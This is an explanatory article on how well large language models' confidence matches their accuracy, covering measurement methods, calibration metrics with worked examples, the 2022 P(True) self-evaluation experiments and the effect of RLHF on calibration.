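# Calibrated Uncertainty in Large Language Models, and How It Holds Up Under Distribution Shift

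## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model's answers read about equally well whether they are right or wrong, so users need another sign of how far to trust each one. One candidate is the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

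Besides calibration, people want ranking ability, meaning that the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

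A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. It continues a prompt and does not reliably answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar.

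Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training. They usually start with examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The latest addition to this process, according to Lambert, is to reward the model for answers confirmed as correct by a program, such as the result of a mathematics problem.

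Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Asking a model to think step by step can be enough to produce one, and it often raises accuracy. A reasoning model has learned, mainly through reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought by default.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The example below uses the multiple-choice question "Which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn?" The answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours. The three procedures follow *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), but the numbers are invented for illustration.

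**Token probability.** The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and looks at the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Suppose B has 0.63, D has 0.18, and A and C have 0.045 each. The other 0.10 goes to tokens that are not options. Dividing each option's probability by the total for the four letters, 0.90, gives 0.70 for B, 0.20 for D, and 0.05 each for A and C. The model's answer is B, with a confidence of 0.70.

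To measure **output consistency**, the researcher asks the same question ten times, sampling with some randomness. If the model answers B nine times and D once, its answer is B and its confidence is 0.90. If the model gives only a letter and the temperature is 1, this is just a slower way to estimate the token probability. The two measures differ at other temperatures, or when the model writes a chain of thought first and different chains lead to different letters.

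**Stated confidence** is a figure the model writes alongside its answer when the prompt asks for one, as in "B, 95%". Papers usually call this verbalized confidence. The model generates the figure token by token, like the rest of its output, and nothing in that process forces it to equal 0.70 or 0.90. Some researchers instead collect phrases such as "probably" and map them to numbers afterwards.

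Which of these measures a researcher can use depends on their access to the model. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that the leading closed reasoning models generally do not expose their token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence as the obvious choice. Output consistency can also be measured without token probabilities, but drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as drawing one.

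Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers because token probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Jupiter", "It's Jupiter" and "the planet Jupiter". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this among the reasons why older methods, designed for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, do not carry over directly. One remedy is to sample several answers and group those with the same meaning. Hu and colleagues also distinguish confidence in a particular answer from uncertainty, which is how widely belief is spread over all possible answers. A model that assigns 0.70 to Jupiter is equally confident in that answer whether the other 0.30 is all on Saturn or spread over every other planet, but its uncertainty is greater in the second case.

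Real confidence figures disagree, just as the invented 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 do. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated of the methods, and the percentage the model stated was the worst. When they retested a smaller group of models without the answer options, hedging phrases were the best calibrated instead. So no ranking of the methods holds for every question format.

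Measured calibration also depends on how confidence is read from the model. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took existing answers from five open models and measured each answer's token probability after different preceding text, keeping the answer and its stated confidence fixed. The average probability was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. They repeated this on four datasets, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change in text reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

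Stated confidence has a similar weakness, in that it can depend on the format in which the model is asked to give it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a penalty for errors. If the three formats measured the same quantity, they should rank the questions in much the same order. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models were all small and from one family, and larger ones may well do better. Still, a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies how the confidence was obtained.

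### The formal definition

The standard definition in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

A language model's confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer at 90% confidence does not show that the 90% was a mistake.

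No finite test can check this condition exactly, because confidence can take any value and few answers will share the same one. Researchers therefore group answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

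Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin b, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

n_b is the number of answers in the bin, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.09 means confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average.

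### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Its overall accuracy is 69%.

The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.6 confidence, since 24 of those 40 answers (60%) are correct. It is overconfident at 0.9, since only 45 of those 60 answers (75%) are correct. The reliability diagram has one point on the diagonal and one point 0.15 below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

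The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, averaged over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. With 45 right and 15 wrong answers at 0.9, and 24 right and 16 wrong at 0.6, the total is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 22.2, or 0.222 per answer. A confidence of 0.5 on every answer always scores 0.25.

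If an answer's true chance of being right is q, then a confidence of p gives an expected Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Lower scores are better, and this expression is smallest when p equals q, so overconfidence and underconfidence both make the expected score worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 of them, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1, so this model's confidence is only a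 weak guide to which answers are wrong.

### Perfectly calibrated and useless

If all 100 answers instead had a confidence of 0.69, calibration would be perfect and the ECE would be 0, because exactly 69% of them are right. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5, because right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. Someone with time to check 40 answers couldn't use confidence to choose them, and would find about 12 errors in a random 40. With the original confidences, they could check the 40 answers at 0.6 and find 16 errors.

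A third variant keeps the two groups and replaces 0.9 with 0.75, the success rate that the larger group actually had.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on all 100 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

It may look odd that the constant 0.69 gets a better Brier score than the original model, which at least separates the answers a little. The reason lies in what the score combines. When all the answers in a group share one confidence figure, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

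Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139 here. The original model has a reliability term of 0.0135 and a resolution of 0.0054, so its miscalibration raises the Brier score by more than its resolution lowers it. The constant has zero for both. Correcting 0.9 to 0.75 brings the reliability term to zero and leaves the resolution unchanged.

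That correction required only a count of past successes. Improving the ranking is harder, because relabelling the two confidence values cannot raise the AUROC above 0.58. The confidence would have to carry more information about individual answers. A model can also rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If its confidence is 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE in ten equal-width bins is about 0.30.

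In practice, a model's stated confidence can behave much like the constant forecaster. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. They first adjusted the figures to fit observed success rates. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins), largely because it stayed near the average success rate. Choosing by ECE alone would favor the less informative signal, since sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

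The importance of each property depends on how the confidence is used. If someone uses it to calculate the expected loss from an error, the number itself has to be right. If the task is to send the least confident 10% of answers to a human reviewer, only the order matters. Most uses need some of both, and a small calibration error is often acceptable if the confidence is more informative. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) illustrates this with two rain forecasters. One always forecasts a 50% chance of rain in a place where it rains half the time. The other is almost always certain and correct, but occasionally gives a probability slightly off the true rate. The second forecaster is miscalibrated but far more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

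### How bins change the result

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 in the example were right instead of 24, the model would be underconfident by 0.15 in that group and overconfident by 0.15 in the 0.9 group. Ten bins of equal width keep the groups separate, giving an ECE of 0.15. With two bins split at 0.5, all 100 answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.75. The ECE drops to 0.03 because the two errors largely cancel.

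Narrow bins, by contrast, tend to make well-calibrated models look worse than they are when samples are small. A bin with one answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap between confidence and accuracy there. ECE adds up the absolute values of these chance gaps, so they cannot cancel across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations with 200 samples that a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence values were spread. This bias also favours uninformative forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event gets an ECE of at least one third, while one who always reports 0.5 gets close to zero.

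Papers differ in how they group predictions into bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions into each of ten bins. The choice matters most for stated confidence, because models use so few distinct values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tested different bins on one set of answers and stated confidences from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins of equal count. Differences of two or three points between papers therefore mean little unless the binning was the same. AUROC and the Brier score need no bins, so they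 are worth reporting alongside ECE.

### Calibrated on which questions?

The probability in the formal definition refers to a particular population of questions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a predictor as calibrated "under the distribution" from which the cases come. A model can therefore be calibrated only with respect to a given set of questions.

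Calibration depends on the set of questions, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the 40 answers with 0.6 confidence in the original example were half history and half chemistry, with 18 of the 20 history answers and 6 of the 20 chemistry answers right. The model's confidence matches its accuracy across both subjects, since 24 of the 40 answers are right. But a chemist who asks the same model only chemistry questions will find that 30% of its answers with 0.6 confidence are right.

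Distribution shift occurs when people ask a model questions that differ from those used to train or check its confidence. For example, the questions might move from general trivia to rare diseases, or from easy problems to hard ones. The correction from 0.9 to 0.75 relies on the assumption that new questions resemble the old ones, and Guo and colleagues state the same assumption for all the correction methods they test. On harder questions, 0.75 could still be much too high.

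## What did the 2022 evidence show about models judging their own answers?

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published experiments on whether a language model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They used base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These models are small and old by current standards, but researchers still use the P(True) method from this work, in which a model estimates the probability that one of its own answers is correct.

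P(True) depends on a model being calibrated when it chooses between fixed options, so the experiments began with multiple choice.

### Lettered options

The tests were the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection from many research groups, along with MMLU and three others. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and LogiQA consists of logic problems. The layout was always the same, shown here with the planet question from the previous section:

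```
Question: Which planet has the shortest day?
Choices:
 (A) Earth
 (B) Jupiter
 (C) Mars
 (D) Saturn
Answer:
```

A model's confidence in each lettered option is the probability it assigns to that letter's token. With this format, the largest models were well calibrated on all five tests, including LogiQA, which was hard for them.

The layout matters because showing the options avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings, and labeling them with letters reduces each answer to one token. BIG-Bench's default layout shows the options without letters, so the model has to write out the full text of its choice. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was poorer with this layout.

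The published calibration curves make the models look slightly better calibrated than they are on their top answers, because the curves include every answer option. The authors calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the top answers alone, and note that it would have been smaller if they had included every option.

Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Accuracy and calibration had no visible relation across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the improvement may not come from larger models knowing more. Later work suggests the effect of size may not be general. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested base models from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on open-ended questions. They measured output consistency over 50 answers to each question, grouped by meaning. When the models answered directly, nearly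 all were well calibrated on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Models can therefore be well calibrated without seeing answer options if the researcher accounts for differences in wording some other way, and the gain from size in 2022 may be mostly specific to the multiple-choice format.

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation for why training on text would produce calibration. During pretraining, a model's loss falls when it assigns more probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most probable answer whenever its confidence is 70%. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during a long training run. Nakkiran and colleagues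 proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They have not proved that training finds all the easy adjustments, but their experiments support this conjecture. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer.

Worked examples in the prompt also improved calibration, which on BIG-Bench was typically good with no examples and better with five. This benefit is less dependable than the 2022 results suggest. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of examples given to LLaMA-30B, a base model from Meta, on four text-classification tasks. A single example raised ECE on three of them. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the first example raised accuracy from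 61% to 93% but worsened calibration, with ECE rising from 0.083 to 0.163. ECE did not return to its starting level until the prompt had eight examples, when it was 0.080 and accuracy was 96%.

Visible options also make a question easier. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the same questions with and without options. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. Most users never give a model lettered options, so good calibration in that format describes a different task from theirs.

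### None of the above

A model can do well on multiple choice just by comparing the options. To test whether a model could judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". If the planet question offered Earth, Mars, Saturn and "none of the above", a model that compares the named planets would choose Saturn, whose day is only a little longer than Jupiter's, when it should reject Saturn and choose "none of the above".

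Replacing an answer option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration for that option much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and neither five nor twenty worked examples fixed this. The replacement makes some MMLU questions ambiguous, but the authors judged that it made sense for the vast majority.

Later models had the same weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions screened for suitability. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal. Scores fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then see that it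 isn't listed.

Tam and colleagues recorded the token probability that GPT-4o mini gave its chosen option, and found that it fell by only about 0.03 on average when "none of the above" was correct. That drop is too small to signal an accuracy loss as large as the one they found across models.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models may answer multiple-choice questions (MCQA) by picking the option that seems least wrong. If a model only ranks the options, one always comes first, and its lead over the others is little evidence that it is true. This hypothesis fits the 2022 results well, but a tendency to avoid the phrase "none of the above" would produce much the same pattern. Training can change the behavior. When Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with this option, its accuracy where "none of the above" was right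 rose from 29% to 58%. Its accuracy where the phrase was a wrong option fell from 64% to 55%, so part of the gain came from the model choosing it more often.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations will develop, five models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly chose "none of the above" in 53% to 99% of cases, and chose it wrongly about a tenth as often. Raman and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 reasoning model recognised 58% of the cases where no option was right. On the finance questions of *RealFin* (2026), GPT-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V3 lost a lot of accuracy. Several other models correctly chose the option more than 85% of the time on the English questions, but gave a sound reason in only 8% to 30% of cases. Some current models have therefore largely overcome the bias, but correctly choosing "none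 of the above" is weak evidence that a model checked each option.

### True or false

Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they showed the model one proposed answer at a time:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest day?
Proposed Answer: Saturn
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models could judge a proposed answer as true or false. The test paired existing multiple-choice questions with either the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, so half of the proposals were true. On BIG-Bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This is a little surprising after the failure with "none of the above", because both formats require judging a single answer without a better one to compare it with. But the True/False format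 presents that judgment as a choice between two explicit lettered options, a format the models already handled well.

The test was also fairly easy, because people had written the options and a random wrong option is often simple to rule out. A model is more likely to rate an answer as plausible when it produced that answer itself.

### P(True), step by step

P(True) applies the same format to the model's own answers. The researcher asks a question without answer options and samples an answer at temperature 1, such as "Saturn". A second prompt repeats the question, gives "Saturn" as the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the next piece of text. The second prompt does not include the source of the proposed answer.

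The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia questions), Lambada (supplying a missing word in a passage), basic arithmetic, GSM8k (school math problems with written solutions), and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

The simplest version, which Kadavath and colleagues call zero-shot, used no examples from the test in question, although its prompt contained six fixed examples they had written. P(True) was poorly calibrated in this version. It was typically close to 50%, and for arithmetic almost every answer, right or wrong, scored above 50%. Even so, the largest model's right answers tended to score noticeably higher than its wrong ones, so P(True) could still help rank answers.

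Twenty worked examples from the same test mostly corrected the confidence scale. The reported benefit of more examples was mainly better calibration, with less improvement in AUROC. This resembles the correction from 0.9 to 0.75 in the previous section.

The researchers also gave the model more information by sampling five answers to the same question and listing them all in the prompt as brainstormed ideas before asking about one of them. If the model is asked about Saturn and the list reads Jupiter, Saturn, Jupiter, Jupiter, Jupiter, the list shows that a rival answer exists and is more common. Performance improved significantly on the short-answer tasks, but less on HumanEval and GSM8k, where two correct solutions can look quite different. Combining the list with 20 worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

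Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the entropy of 200 sampled answers could indicate correctness. Entropy is low when a model keeps giving the same answer. On TriviaQA, it was lower on average for questions the model got right. On HumanEval, it became less useful as models grew, because the larger models solved harder problems and wrote many different correct programs. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, avoids that problem because it does not treat variety as a sign of error.

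Models have trouble judging their own answers partly because their mistakes tend to be the ones their own knowledge can't rule out, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain the difficulty. When models of each size judged answers from models of every size, smaller models' answers were always easier to classify, and larger models were better judges. A larger model has the knowledge to rule out more of a smaller model's mistakes.

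More recent measurements of P(True) also show better ranking than calibration. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) applied a version of P(True) to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in six languages. Average AUROC on their three tests was between 0.69 and 0.82, which is fair to good, but ECE was between 0.27 and 0.37, which is poor. The models were assistants, not base models, which could account for much of the difference from the 2022 results.

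Translating the instruction that asks for the judgment, while holding the answer fixed, changed ECE by up to 0.04 on average and AUROC by no more than 0.02. P(True) for individual answers could change much more, so it can be badly wrong on a single answer even when it ranks answers fairly well on average. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

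### Accuracy above 0.5

To show the practical value of P(True), Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those where P(True) was above 0.5. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and P(True) exceeds 0.5 for 30 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Keeping only those 45 answers raises accuracy from 40% to 67%, but it also discards 10 right answers.

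The answers that the 52-billion-parameter model accepted were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap widened as models grew. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" concludes that checking improves faster than answering as models get larger. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to have models supervise their own or each other's work, and it was not guaranteed, because larger models' mistakes are also harder to spot.

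However, the comparison mixes ranking with calibration, because it depends on 0.5 being the right threshold. In the zero-shot arithmetic test, almost every answer scored above 0.5, so that threshold would have removed almost nothing, however well the scores ranked the answers. A higher threshold might have worked much better. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

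The growing advantage of checking has not carried over to every stronger model and task. *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) tested models on Indian riddles, asking them to answer and then say "Yes" or "No" to whether their answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 39%. It accepted all of its right answers but rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. Per 100 answers, it therefore accepted about 39 right and 58 wrong, so accuracy among accepted answers was 40%, barely above the original 39%. This shows that asking a strong model to check itself can be almost useless, although the model's underlying probabilities may still have contained a useful ranking that yes-or-no answers don't show.

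### How far the 2022 results reach

All of these confidences were token probabilities, so the results leave open whether stated confidence would be any good.

The worked examples also came from the same test as the questions. On BIG-Bench they came from the same subtask, and on MMLU from anywhere in the test. This matters for P(True), which was poorly calibrated without such examples. Twenty judged answers from a test show the model what the test's questions look like, and perhaps roughly how often it answers them correctly. Someone asking a model a new kind of question has no such examples. The good calibration of P(True) was therefore shown only without distribution shift. The multiple-choice results are less limited by this, because calibration there was typically good without any examples. The same paper also tested transfer directly, using models trained to predict whether they know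 the answer before giving it, a prediction called P(IK). Their calibration was worse on new tasks.

Nearly all the results in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" are for base models, whereas the public mostly uses assistants. The paper predicts that further training would harm calibration. A brief check on models trained with RLHF supported this, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed the problem.

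The most fundamental limit of these experiments is that they cannot show whether a model is judging what is true or what people would say. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". A base model learns to imitate human writing, so if most people who write about a subject share a mistake, the model can assign that mistake a high probability and predict the text very well. On most trivia and arithmetic, what people say is true, so a model could give a right answer a high P(True) by judging either one.

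TruthfulQA should help distinguish knowledge of the truth from knowledge of common opinion, since its questions target popular misconceptions. The largest models were well calibrated on it, which is some evidence that they register more than common opinion. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the models saw lettered options, and the correct option in TruthfulQA can sometimes be identified without the question. Raman and colleagues cite a finding by Turner and Kurzeja that a simple decision tree gets almost 80% right this way. The 2022 experiments also did not use P(True) on free-form answers to TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that base models could well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because their explanation of calibration requires questions that resemble the training text, and they think TruthfulQA's questions do not.

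Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested a True/False check on TruthfulQA, with five small open models choosing among options. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of hard school science questions, the check worked very well for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.56 for the average token probability of the answer. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC fell to 0.67 for the same model and was 0.36 for TinyLlama, the smallest model, which means that TinyLlama tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, but it also differs from ARC-Challenge in other ways, and Phalod does not claim to have isolated the cause. Still, the drop is what one would expect if a model judges an answer partly by how often people give it.

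## What does training a model into an assistant do to its calibration?

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes it more useful and often more accurate. It also tends to make the model's token probabilities too high, mainly because pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different things.

### Why reward favors overconfidence

Suppose that on some group of questions B is the right answer 70% of the time and D the other 30%, and the model cannot tell which questions are which. During pretraining on text that gives the right answers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what actually came next. If the model assigns p to B and the rest to D, its average loss is

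−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The expected loss is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61, so the model does best by matching the true frequencies. At p = 0.99 the expected loss is 1.39, because the loss is large each time the answer is D.

Now suppose B has a 0.7 chance of being right, and developers give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers B with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. A calibrated model, which answers B with probability 0.7, gets an average reward of 0.58, while a model that always answers B gets 0.70. Any reward that is higher on average for B has this effect, including a score based on people's preferences. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps the probability below 1 but does not bring it back to 0.7. Some researchers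 design rewards that depend on confidence, but the standard ones do not.

The loss of calibration therefore comes from the training objective, not from post-training as such. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses using the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so it should harm calibration less than reinforcement learning does.

### The early comparisons

In the 2022 Anthropic work, Kadavath and colleagues briefly checked an RLHF model, and their results fit this account. The model looked very miscalibrated, but softening its probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. RLHF seems to have acted much like a lower temperature, concentrating probability on answers the model already favored. They also note that in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

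OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a better-known comparison. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are probably lower than they would be for the top answers alone. The report compares only the start and end of post-training, so it doesn't show which stage made calibration worse. It also attributes a large gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA to RLHF, so worse calibration did not mean a worse model overall.

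*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in an open model, Meta's Llama-2-70B. RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. For example, if T = 2.5, the power is 0.4, and two options with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.980 and 0.302. Dividing 0.980 by their total, 1.282, gives a new confidence of 0.76. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.60 into 0.54. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on questions with known answers.

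With two options, this adjustment never changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, as it did with the earlier correction from 0.9 to 0.75.

Temperature scaling also cannot lower a model's confidence in the preferred of two options below 0.5, so it cannot correct a model that is wrong more often than right. It applies the same temperature to every question, so if a model is overconfident about law and well calibrated about history, a temperature that fixes law will make it underconfident about history. Like any correction fitted to past answers, it can also fail under distribution shift. A single temperature worked on three evaluations in 2022, which is encouraging, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that temperature could not undo.

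### Asking the assistant for a number

If RLHF distorts token probabilities, stated confidence might be a better measure. Tian and colleagues tested this on five assistants: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples. They therefore compared stated confidence with how consistently each model gave the same answer.

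In the simplest prompt, the model gave one guess and the probability that it was correct. Another prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable. These are the ECE figures for GPT-4:

| Test | Ten samples | Ten samples, temperature-scaled | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
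| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues report that their methods often cut ECE by about half. For GPT-4, much of that gain depended on asking for several guesses. With one guess, stated confidence was only slightly better than sampling on SciQ. The idea of asking for several guesses came from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. In the TruthfulQA row, ECE was still 0.334 after temperature scaling. This may be partly because ten samples give a coarse estimate of probability. If all ten agree, the estimate is 1, and temperature scaling can't lower it because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

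The results were weaker for some other models. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its samples on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and slightly worse on TruthfulQA.

Better-calibrated confidence did not reliably rank answers better. Tian and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy as the least confident answers are discarded, where higher is better. This measure also depends on the model's overall accuracy, so it isn't the same as AUROC. For GPT-4, stated confidence with one guess scored about the same as sampling on TriviaQA (0.937 against 0.950) and much better on TruthfulQA (0.622 against 0.462). But stated confidence scored lower than sampling for Claude 1 on SciQ (0.663 against 0.786) and for Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA (0.793 against 0.865). In those two cases, sampling would have been a better way to choose which answers to check.

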